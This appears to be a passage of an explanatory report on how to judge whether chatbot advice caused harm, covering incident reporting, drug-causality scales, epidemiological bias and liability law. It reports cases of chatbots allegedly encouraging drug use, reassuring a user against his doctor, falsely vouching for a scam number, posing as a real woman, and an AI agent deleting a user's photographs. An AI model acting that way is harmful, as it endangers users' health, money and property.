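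Researchers could reduce the intrusion by asking only for logs from the weeks before an illness. But in Nelson's case, those logs would have left out the earlier period when the chatbot went from refusing his questions to answering them. The need for consent also affects who takes part. A patient who believes that ChatGPT is spying on her may refuse, and a patient who has died can't agree, though relatives may be able to supply the logs.

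### What companies have to report

Reiter wrote in April 2026 that governments do not require anyone to report chatbot incidents. The European Union is a partial exception. Its AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain outcomes, including a death or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The word "indirectly" matters for advice because the harm always comes through a person who acts on it. A poisoning like the bromide patient's could therefore qualify, though a broken friendship would not.

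The Act requires two groups of companies to report such incidents. The first is providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for screening job applicants and prioritising emergency patients. They have up to 15 days after learning of a serious incident to tell national authorities, or 10 if someone has died. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, in most cases until as late as December 2027. The delay makes little difference to general chatbots because a system's category depends on its intended purpose, and OpenAI's terms, for example, rule out diagnosis and treatment.

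The Act covers general chatbots mainly through the models they run on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that developers must also report serious incidents if their AI poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 calculations to train, and the leading models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude almost certainly exceed that threshold. The reporting duty began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce it with fines began a year later. A small firm that builds a diet chatbot on another company's model would not normally have this duty.

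A developer can report only the harms it knows about. If the bromide patient had lived in Paris, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report until he, his doctors or a journalist contacted the company. It could then have looked for the transcript that his doctors never saw, if he hadn't deleted it. But the Act doesn't require the authorities to publish these reports, so the public databases may still have to rely on news reports.

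## How can one tell whether the advice caused the harm?

Someone with both the transcript and the medical records can see that a harm followed an answer, but not that the answer caused it. To establish the cause, they have to work out what would have happened without the answer, either to one person or to a population. For example, they might ask whether advice harmed the man who ate sodium bromide, or whether AI advice increases harm among everyone who consults a chatbot about their health.

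The answer for one person can differ from the answer for users as a whole. If chatbots persuade a thousand people with blood clots to go to hospital and one to stay in bed, they have reduced harm overall but still injured that one person. Drug-safety specialists also use separate methods for single cases and for groups. According to its *Clinical assessment*, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which works with the World Health Organization (WHO), has one system for grading single reports of side effects. It judges groups of reports by the Bradford Hill criteria, which include how strong a link is and whether different studies find it.

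### Compared with what?

Under the but-for test, advice caused a harm if, without the advice, the harm would not have happened or would have happened later. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) traces the idea to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the AI had given different advice or none, so this counterfactual is always an estimate.

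An investigator also has to choose which counterfactual to use. Drug researchers face the same choice, as Höfler explains. A trial that compares a new drug with a dummy pill measures whether the drug works, while one that compares it with an existing drug measures whether it works better. The bromide case allows at least four comparisons:

| Instead of the answer he read | What might have happened | What the comparison measures |
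|---|---|---|
| No answer | He gives up, or looks elsewhere, since he already wanted to cut out chloride | The effect of having a chatbot to ask |
| A better answer, with a warning and a question about his purpose | He probably doesn't eat bromide | The effect of the flaw in the answer |
| A web search | He finds a chemistry page that lists bromide, or a medical page about bromism | The effect of using a chatbot instead of a search engine |
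| A friend's opinion | The friend asks why, and probably never thinks of bromide | The effect of using a chatbot instead of asking a person |

Whether an answer looks harmful can depend on what it is compared with. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* compares the chatbot's answer with a medical expert's advice, and concludes that an expert would be highly unlikely to mention sodium bromide to someone who wanted a salt substitute. But the man had not asked an expert, and many people who consult a chatbot have no doctor to ask. A victim's lawyer will tend to compare the answer with a better one, and the company's lawyer will tend to compare it with a web search. Both comparisons are legitimate, so anyone who claims that advice caused a harm should say which one they are using.

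The effect of a harmful answer also depends on what the AI would have said instead. Höfler gives the example of a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. If he had never smoked, his risk of heart disease would have been lower too, so he might have lived much longer than if chemotherapy had cured the cancer and left his other risks unchanged. Similarly, if ChatGPT had refused to tell Sam Nelson how much to take, he would still have had the drugs and the wish to take them. A reply that got him into treatment would have changed much more.

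### Grading advice like a medicine

Doctors often have to judge whether a medicine caused a patient's symptoms, and they have standard scales for grading the evidence. *Adverse drug reaction and causality assessment scales* (Zaki, 2011) describes the two most widely used. One of them, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's WHO-UMC system, has four grades (certain, probable, possible and unlikely) and two categories for cases that lack information. A reaction is "certain" only if the timing fits, the symptoms fade as expected after the patient stops the drug, and no disease or other drug can explain them. If something else could also explain the symptoms, the reaction is only "possible".

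The other method, from *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981), turns similar criteria into ten questions. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver injury from drugs, gives instructions for scoring them. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

The table scores the bromide case twice on the Naranjo scale, first for whether bromide caused the man's illness and then for whether ChatGPT's answer caused him to take bromide. A question scores 0 if its answer is unknown or it doesn't apply.

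| Question (points for yes / no) | Bromide → illness | Answer → taking bromide |
|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports? (+1 / 0) | Yes: +1 | No: 0 |
| Did the event follow the suspected cause? (+2 / −1) | Yes: +2 | Yes, by his account: +2 |
| Did it improve when the cause stopped? (+1 / 0) | Yes: +1 | Inapplicable: 0 |
| Did it return when the cause did? (+2 / −1) | Nobody tried: 0 | Nobody tried: 0 |
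| Could something else alone have caused it? (−1 / +2) | Uncertain: 0 | Uncertain: 0 |
| Did it return with a dummy treatment? (−1 / +1) | Nobody tried: 0 | Inapplicable: 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic amount? (+1 / 0) | Yes: +1 | No transcript: 0 |
| Did a larger dose make it worse, or a smaller one better? (+1 / 0) | Unknown: 0 | Inapplicable: 0 |
| Had he reacted this way before? (+1 / 0) | No: 0 | Unknown: 0 |
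| Does objective evidence confirm the event? (+1 / 0) | Yes: +1 | Yes, his blood test: +1 |
| Total | 6 (probable) | 3 (possible) |

The evidence that bromide made him ill is strong. The main reason for doubt is that he also lacked vitamin B12, and a severe deficiency can cause psychosis. But he had also recently developed acne, unsteadiness and unusual thirst, which his doctors took as further signs of bromism. However a rater judges the vitamin deficiency, the total score stays between 5 and 8, which is "probable".

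The evidence that ChatGPT's answer led him to take bromide is much weaker, mainly because the transcript is missing. A laboratory test found over 200 times the normal maximum of bromide in his blood, but there is no comparable record of the answer he read. The reply that his doctors later got from ChatGPT doesn't show what it had told him. He might also have come across bromide elsewhere, since he was already determined to avoid chloride.

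On this scale, a transcript would add only one point, for proof of exposure. The grade would remain "possible" unless the transcript also helped to rule out other explanations. The scale therefore understates the transcript's value, because the exact words could show whether ChatGPT had recommended eating bromide, warned against it or discussed only cleaning.

Naranjo and colleagues designed their scale for drug reactions, not advice. Their definition of a drug reaction excludes accidental poisoning and drug abuse, so it wouldn't cover the bromide case or Nelson's death. Some of the scale's questions also have no good equivalent for advice. A drug gradually leaves the body after a patient stops taking it, but a user may go on believing an answer for years after closing the chat.

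Other questions used to judge whether a drug caused a reaction apply better to AI advice. One is whether the reaction returns when the patient takes a dummy pill. The psychosis case that Pierre and colleagues describe is a little like this, because the woman relapsed after losing sleep, although ChatGPT had done little to encourage her delusions that time. The relapse suggests that lack of sleep was an important cause, but it doesn't show that she would have fallen ill the first time without the chatbot.

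Even for medicines, these grades depend partly on who assigns them. Naranjo and colleagues had six raters grade 63 cases. Pairs of raters agreed on 41–57% of the cases without the scale and 83–92% with it, and they disagreed most on the question about other causes. Detailed questions don't always improve agreement. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, compared the WHO-UMC system, which relies on the rater's overall judgement, with a newer flowchart. Two raters gave the same grade in 34 of 48 cases with WHO-UMC, but in only 22 with the flowchart.

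Missing information is also common. Murali, Suppes and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the Naranjo scale to evaluate adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 1,676 reactions at a children's hospital. For four of the scale's ten questions, the answer was "unknown" more than 85% of the time. Investigators would probably lack even more information about advice that people followed at home.

*Digital Adverse Events* proposes a similar category for chatbots, covering unintended mental or social harms that follow the use of a digital system, without assuming that the system caused them. Doctors could then record a case before anyone has settled the cause, but the category doesn't cover a poisoning or a lost pension.

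### What "five times as likely" would mean

For a population, researchers compare how often harm occurs among people who followed the advice and people who didn't. The risk ratio, or RR, is the first rate divided by the second. If the advice is the only relevant difference between the groups, then:

share of harm among the exposed that is due to exposure = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

The Canadian Medical Association's survey found that people who followed AI health advice were five times as likely to report harm. Suppose 50 in every 1,000 followers had a bad reaction, compared with 10 in every 1,000 other people. Ten of the 50 would then have had one anyway, and the advice would account for the other 40. Those 40 are 80% of the followers who had a bad reaction, or (5 − 1) ÷ 5, but only 4% of all followers.

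Even with perfect data, the formula can miss cases in which advice makes a harm happen sooner. Suppose a man has an ulcer that would have bled in December, but he takes aspirin on a chatbot's advice and it bleeds in June. The advice caused the June bleed, but a study that counts patients who bled during the year would count him either way. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* discusses this as the difference between "excess" cases, which would not otherwise have occurred in the period, and "etiologic" cases, in which the exposure played a part. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* shows that the two measures differ when some of the people harmed would have suffered the same harm later.

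A risk ratio measured across a population can also inform a judgement about one person. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean court case about smoking, explains that a ratio above 2 puts the probability of causation above 50% for a typical member of the group. A ratio below 2 doesn't rule out causation, because the probability calculated from the ratio is only a minimum.

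Investigators can sometimes estimate the risks for a specific case. *Medicolegal Causation Investigation of Bacterial Endocarditis Associated with an Oral Surgery Practice* describes a woman who developed a heart infection after dental surgery. In one year, 14 of the practice's 3,756 patients (0.37%) developed the same infection, and the investigators compared that risk with her risk from other causes. The same kind of calculation for the bromide patient would require knowing how many people who want to give up chloride choose bromide without asking a chatbot, and nobody has that figure.

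### Why the true share may be lower

The 80% figure holds only if the groups are otherwise alike, and they probably aren't. People with a chronic illness have more reason to ask a chatbot about their health, and more chances to have a bad reaction to something. Poor access to care could have a similar effect, since someone who can't see a doctor may get worse whether or not they follow a chatbot's advice. CP24's *Are Canadians turning to AI for medical advice* (2026) reports a later Canadian survey in which 47% of respondents rated their access to a family doctor or clinic as poor. The medical association's president-elect, Bolu Ogunyemi, said poor access was a large part of why people turn to AI.

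Illness and poor access are possible confounders, meaning outside factors that affect both who follows the advice and who comes to harm. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out how large a false effect such a factor can create. Let *a* be how many times as common the factor is among followers as among others, and *b* how many times it multiplies the risk of harm. The largest risk ratio that it can produce by itself is:

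(a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

To find out what could explain the whole Canadian result, set this equal to 5 and assume that both links have the same strength, *x*. Then x² ÷ (2x − 1) = 5, and the relevant solution is what *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* calls the E-value:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 5 + √20 ≈ 9.5

Suppose, for example, that everyone who follows the advice has a chronic illness, but only about 105 of every 1,000 other people do. Suppose also that 19% of ill people have a bad reaction in a year, compared with 2% of healthy people. About 190 of every 1,000 followers would then have a bad reaction. Among 1,000 others, about 20 of the 105 ill people and 18 of the 895 healthy people would have one, or 38 in total. Followers would have bad reactions at five times the rate of the others, even though the advice harmed nobody.

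A confounder that strong seems unlikely, but a weaker one could still account for much of the result.

| Strength of both links | Largest false ratio it can create | Lowest possible true ratio | Lowest share due to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 1 | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 3.75 | 73% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 6 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 9.5 | 5 | 1 | 0% |

If one link is weaker than 9.5, the other has to be stronger. For example, if chronic illness were only six times as common among followers, it would have to multiply the risk of harm by 25 to explain the entire fivefold figure. The calculation treats that figure as exact. The medical association's announcement gives no plausible range for it, so we can't calculate how much confounding would make the result compatible with chance.

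### What the E-value leaves out

The E-value measures resistance to confounding, but not to errors in what people report. According to CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026), people who followed AI advice were more likely "to say" that they had suffered a negative effect "as a result", so respondents judged both whether they had been harmed and what had caused it. A woman who gets a headache after taking a supplement on ChatGPT's advice may count it as harm, while someone who gets the same headache without having taken anything would not. It is also unclear what people in the comparison group blamed for their harm, since they hadn't followed AI advice.

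If followers were five times as likely as others to report the same experience as harm, that alone could produce the whole result. Smaller errors can combine with confounding. Smith, Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds*, multiply the two effects. If the reporting error and both links of the confounder have the same strength, the condition becomes:

x³ ÷ (2x − 1) ≥ 5, so x ≈ 2.9

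If people who followed the advice were about three times as likely as those who didn't to report the same experience as harm, a confounder with links of about 3 could account for the rest. Such a confounder is much more plausible than one with links of 9.5. Bias in who joined the online survey could further reduce the strength required.

Errors can also hide harm. People who never realise that advice was wrong won't report it, so the true ratio could be above 5, though the people most likely to report harm are probably those who already distrust the advice. A doctor's judgement would help with both kinds of error, but the survey of Canadian doctors who had stepped in after patients followed false online information has no comparison group, so it can't provide a risk ratio. The Canadian figures justify investigation, but they don't support the claim that AI advice causes 80% of the harm its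 followers report.

### Several causes of the same harm

A harm usually has several causes, and each may be necessary. Alex Rivlin, the man who called a false cruise-line helpline, would not have paid the fraudster if Google's AI hadn't given him the number, if the fraudster hadn't published it, if he had found the real number in the cruise line's app, or if his card company had refused the payment. By the but-for test, each of these acts and omissions caused the whole loss.

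*Educational note* describes a model of causation from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A harm occurs when a set of "component causes" is complete, and different sets can lead to the same harm. In a younger woman, for example, smoking and the contraceptive pill may together be part of the set that causes a heart attack, while an older man may have a heart attack without either. Similarly, one fraud might require an AI answer and another only a search advert.

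This is why the shares needn't add up to 100%. Take 100 imaginary victims of false helplines:

- Without the criminals, none of them would have lost money, so the criminals account for 100%.
- Without the AI's answer, 70 would have found the real number, so the answer accounts for 70%.
- With a delay at the bank, 50 would have realised their mistake in time, so the lack of a delay accounts for 50%.

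The shares add up to 220% because many of the losses needed two or three of these causes and are counted once for each. Each share measures how much of the harm would disappear if that cause were removed. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar confusion in cancer research, where people have taken a 25% share for the major known risk factors for breast cancer as proof that the other 75% is unexplained.

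The shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose a chatbot and the top search result both give a customer the same false phone number, and the customer would have called it after seeing either. Removing one would change nothing, so under a strict but-for test neither caused the loss. That conclusion is clearly wrong, so investigators also need to trace how the harm came about. *Unraveling Causality* treats these as separate questions, "what if?" and "why does it happen?"

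The user's illness and wording can also make the cause harder to identify. In the psychosis case, the woman's lack of sleep and her own prompts may have contributed, as well as ChatGPT's replies. Pierre and colleagues note that it is unclear how often chatbots bring on a new psychosis and how often they worsen an existing illness. The chatbot could be a cause either way. Without it, a person with a new psychosis might have stayed well, and a person who was already ill might have had a milder illness. Deciding how much blame each cause deserves requires a judgement beyond the but-for test, for example about who was careless or who could most easily have prevented the harm.

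### Didn't the user choose to do it?

A common objection is that the user made a free choice. In the bromide case, the man read an answer, then chose to order a chemical and eat it for three months. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to terms under which users should not rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source.

Advice can be a cause of harm even when the person freely chose to follow it. Höfler makes the same point about a doctor's prescription, which has an effect only if the patient takes the medicine. Advice normally works by influencing choices, so if a free choice always ruled out advice as a cause, no advice, good or bad, could cause anything.

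The objection is more persuasive as a reason to doubt that the advice changed what the person did. Someone who has already decided may do the same thing whatever the chatbot replies. In the donation experiment with ChatGPT-5.5, people who received advice gave about as much as those who received none. The same doubt applies to Nelson, who was interested in drugs before ChatGPT helped him with them.

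One reply to the objection is that chatbots can personalise their advice, which may make it more persuasive. The British trial and the Google DeepMind study have conflicting results on whether it does. Personalisation matters more clearly when the user has mentioned an ulcer or recent surgery and the chatbot still recommends something dangerous, because the user may reasonably assume that the advice takes the condition into account.

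After his stroke, Thongbue Wongbandue may have found the chatbot's claim to be a real woman more convincing than most people would, but his condition doesn't rule out the claim as a cause of the harm. The same reasoning applies to drugs under the instructions for the Naranjo scale. According to LiverTox, a factor that makes a patient more susceptible does not count as an alternative cause.

People also rely on chatbots for information they don't have. The man who asked Meta AI about a Facebook helpline called the number only after Meta AI wrongly told him it was genuine, so his decision to call is weak evidence that he would have called anyway. The evidence would be stronger if he had ignored a clear warning.

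## Who is legally answerable?

A court has to decide for one side even when doctors can't tell whether an AI's answer caused an illness. The person suing normally wins only if their account is more likely true than not. In a negligence claim, they must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach harmed them. In a strict product liability claim, they must show a defect in the product instead of a breach, so a company can lose even if it was careful.

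Suppose the man who ate sodium bromide had sued OpenAI:

| Element | What he would have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | OpenAI should take reasonable care over answers about what people eat | No settled rule covers general-purpose chatbots |
| Breach or defect | The reply was careless, or the software was unsafe by design | Nobody has the transcript, and a reply about cleaning would have been correct |
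| Causation | He would not have eaten bromide without the reply, and the harm was a foreseeable result | He had already decided to remove chloride from his diet |
| Damage | He spent three weeks in hospital | His poor diet may have caused part of the illness |

### Mushrooms and flight charts

American courts decided who is liable for harm caused by wrong information long before chatbots existed. In 1988 two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* when choosing wild mushrooms to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought copies from a British company and neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher. It held that product liability covers physical things and not the ideas in a book, and that a publisher has no duty to check a book's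 accuracy.

The same court had already reached the opposite result on charts for pilots. Jeppesen, an American company, turned government data into charts for instrument landings. In *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981), which followed an airliner crash near Las Vegas, the court agreed that a chart was defective because its two views seemed to be drawn to the same scale but were not. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it held Jeppesen liable for a crash in Alaska that killed six people, even though the chart had correctly reproduced a faulty government procedure.

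The judges in *Winter* explained the difference by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also count as a tool when it fails to produce its intended result.

Like the guide, a chatbot replies in words, but like a tool, it takes in the details of a user's problem and returns a result to act on. OpenAI is in a weaker position than the mushroom publisher because its own software composes the replies. *Brocklesby* could help victims of false helplines, since an AI that repeats a criminal's phone number is also copying someone else's error.

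### Product, service or speech?

The most detailed ruling on how this law applies to chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired some of its engineers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to win, so Conway made no finding about what caused the death.

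Character.AI argued that its app was a service. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Conway held that the app is a product when a claim concerns defects in the app, but not when it concerns the "ideas or expressions" inside it. The alleged defects included a lack of age checks and reporting tools. Conway also held that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the companies could control, which was enough to allege a duty of care.

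The companies also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. According to AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct*, Character.AI argued that American courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. But the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech.

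Eric Goldman, a law professor, strongly disagrees with the ruling. In his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that words strung together are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is. He also calls the line between an app's design and its content illusory, because nobody can discuss its defects without discussing what it does. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the ruling too.

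Goldman's second objection is less convincing for an age check, which can be described without mentioning any reply. But it is a serious problem for lawsuits over advice, where most of the alleged fault is in the words. If Scott Winters's account is right, the reply that his groin pain was probably nothing dangerous was content, while the loss of reminders to see a doctor could count as design. Lawyers therefore have good reason to build their cases around features such as fading reminders, even when one bad sentence did more of the harm.

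OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its California court filings, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the court agrees, strict product liability claims could fail, but negligence claims could continue. Each side can cite earlier rulings on social media. In 2023 a California state court found Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state examined each feature separately.

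A claimant alleging a design defect often also has to show that a safer design was possible. The National Law Review notes that this may be hard with a language model, because no single line of code produces a particular reply. But the claimant may not need to explain how the model produced its reply. If another version of the same chatbot reliably recognised the emergency, that would be good evidence that a safer design existed.

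American companies may also have a defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most claims over content that other people supplied. In 2026 Google used it to defeat a lawsuit over fraudulent investment apps in its app store, though the plaintiffs can still amend their complaint (Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*). Google could make a similar argument about a false helpline number that its AI copied from a web page. The defence looks weaker for Meta AI's assurance that a scammer's number was genuine, since the assurance didn't come from a web page.

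### Does the user's own act break the chain?

Legal causation has two parts. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the defendant's conduct (the but-for test), and it must be closely enough connected to that conduct (what American lawyers call proximate cause). Someone else's act can break that connection, but usually only if it was unforeseeable.

People ask for advice in order to act on it, so a company can readily foresee that they will. The faulty flight charts also did harm only because pilots followed them. Actions that go beyond the advice are harder to foresee. Sam Nelson had drunk alcohol despite the warning in ChatGPT's last reply, so OpenAI could argue that he departed from the advice. His family could respond that a company should expect people who misuse drugs to ignore part of a mixed message.

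American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that ends other people's responsibility, with exceptions such as when a hospital has the person in its care. Families suing chatbot companies over a suicide must overcome that rule or show that an exception applies. When the victims are strangers, there is also the question of whether the company could have known of the danger. OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In another wrongful-death case, a federal judge noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over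 chatbot role won't be halted*).

The lawsuits against social media companies suggest how courts might handle long causal chains. School districts sued over the cost of dealing with harm to their pupils, and the companies argued that these costs were too remote from their conduct. In *MDL 3047 First Order re School District Complaint*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California mostly rejected that argument but excluded some allegations involving unforeseeable acts by others. In March 2026, juries in state courts in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). These cases concern products that children used for years, so they are better precedents for Raine and Garcia than for a case about a single wrong answer on medicine.

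Even if a court finds that the advice caused the injury, the user's own carelessness can reduce the payment. If a jury values the injury at $1 million and finds the user 60% responsible, a California court would award $400,000. In many other states the user would get nothing, because they were more than half to blame.

### What the small print can do

OpenAI's terms tell users not to rely on ChatGPT alone or use it for diagnosis. OpenAI can use these terms both as a contract that limits what it owes and as a warning that makes it unreasonable to rely on the answer.

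Warnings that ChatGPT can invent facts helped OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had told a journalist about a nonexistent legal complaint against Mark Walters, a radio host. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI argued that its terms warn of invented facts and that the journalist knew this one was false. A Georgia judge initially let the case proceed, but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of the warnings. The journalist had not believed the answer, whereas someone who sues over advice has usually believed it and acted on it.

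The terms also don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as Nippon Life, the insurer suing OpenAI over a user's litigation. In Britain, a business cannot use its terms to exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. A general warning may also count for less if the rest of the product gives a different impression.

A company whose chatbot misled a customer could not successfully defend itself by pointing to the correct information on its website. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada argued that he should have read the correct rule on a page linked in the reply, and that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information.

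In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected both arguments. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website and that customers have no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the tribunal accepted that he had relied on the chatbot. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

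The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was unusually easy to prove. Air Canada was selling Moffatt the ticket, it had written the rule that its chatbot got wrong, and the loss was the difference between two prices. A company whose general chatbot gives the wrong price for an airline's ticket has no such relationship with the passenger.

### The lawsuits against AI companies

None of the five cases in the table has produced a ruling on whether a chatbot's replies caused the harm.

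| Case | Alleged harm | Main claims or allegations | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) | Death of a 14-year-old | Defective design, negligence, failure to warn | Settled in January 2026, before trial |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) | Death of a 16-year-old | Defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death, unfair competition | Pending |
| Sam Nelson's parents (May 2026) | Fatal overdose | ChatGPT encouraged his drug use | Pending |
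| Scott Winters (July 2026) | Blood clot in the lungs | Practising medicine without a licence, poor safeguards | Pending |
| David Rosenthal (October 2026) | Mental-health crisis and hospital stay | Unlicensed medical advice | Pending |

Because Garcia settled, no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and no jury heard evidence about the cause. Other judges can follow her reasoning but don't have to.

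Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in San Francisco in August 2025. MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety* lists strict liability and negligence among their claims. In its court reply that November, OpenAI denied causing the death. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use, which required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited bypassing safeguards. If the case reaches a jury, the transcripts will be evidence for both sides, since they contain both the referrals to help and the replies the family blames.

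Raine is now part of a coordinated proceeding. Under the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), one judge manages similar cases together so that common questions need to be decided only once. The proceeding began with 12 cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight in the original request involved deaths, of people aged 16 to 48. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 cases by 1 December, and that a central dispute was still whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. A ruling on that question would affect every family, but each would still have to prove what caused its own loss.

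Nelson's parents have the strongest written evidence in the three health cases, because his chat logs contain his questions and ChatGPT's replies. Their main difficulty is proving that he would have lived if the replies had been different.

Winters argues that ChatGPT crossed the line from giving information to practising medicine, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT doesn't replace medical professionals. Even if a court agrees that ChatGPT needed a licence, Winters will probably still have to prove that its reply caused his injury, by showing that a better reply would have sent him to hospital sooner or kept him moving.

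Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, makes a similar claim. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his allegation that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him dosages and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor. He was in hospital with mental-health problems soon after he began consulting it in 2025. Given that timing, the advice could have made him ill, but he could also have consulted ChatGPT because he was already ill.

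Another lawsuit from autumn 2026 concerns a woman with epilepsy who died earlier that year. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If the transcript contains the schedule and medical records show that she followed it, this case could provide much better evidence of causation than one about general reassurance.

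On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Consumer-protection law generally lets a state act against deceptive claims without proving that a particular answer injured a particular person, so the states could win without any court deciding how much harm AI advice causes.

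### New laws on software and medical advice

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which avoids the American dispute over whether software is one. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and older ones stay under the 1985 rules. A major update to an existing chatbot can count as a new product. Member states have until the same date to write the Directive into national law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but an injured person can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company.

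The Directive also makes cases easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include transcripts or test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the product is defective and the injury is of a kind typically caused by such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant can also obtain a presumption of a defect or causal link by showing that it is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

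But the Directive's introductory text states that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly recommended applying grated horseradish to the skin for two to five hours, rather than two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. AI companies will probably argue that a chatbot's answer is like that column. Claimants can respond that their complaint is about the software that generated the answer. European courts may have to draw much the same line between design and content as Conway did.

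The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money sent to a false helpline or lost in a bad investment. The photographs that Claude Cowork deleted would count as private data, but their owner recovered them from a backup, so there may be little to compensate.

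California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits companies from giving the impression that an AI system holds a healthcare licence or that a licensed person is providing its advice. A chatbot character that presents itself as a licensed psychologist could break this law, and the state's licensing boards can act against the company. But the law doesn't prohibit a chatbot from answering medical questions. Winters and Rosenthal go further, arguing that the advice itself amounted to unlicensed practice. If courts accept that, companies may have to restrict even accurate answers about an individual's treatment.

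Congress has not passed a general law on AI liability. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That description fits an AI agent that breaks into a stranger's server better than it fits advice, because a user who follows bad medical advice is not a third party and the action is the user's own.

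### Who bears the loss on an authorised payment?

Fraud victims seldom need to sue an AI company if a bank or card company refunds them. Whether they get a refund depends on the country and the payment method.

| What happened | Who usually bears the loss in the US | Who usually bears it in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses the victim's card or account details | The bank or card company, apart from a small sum | The bank or card company, apart from a small sum |
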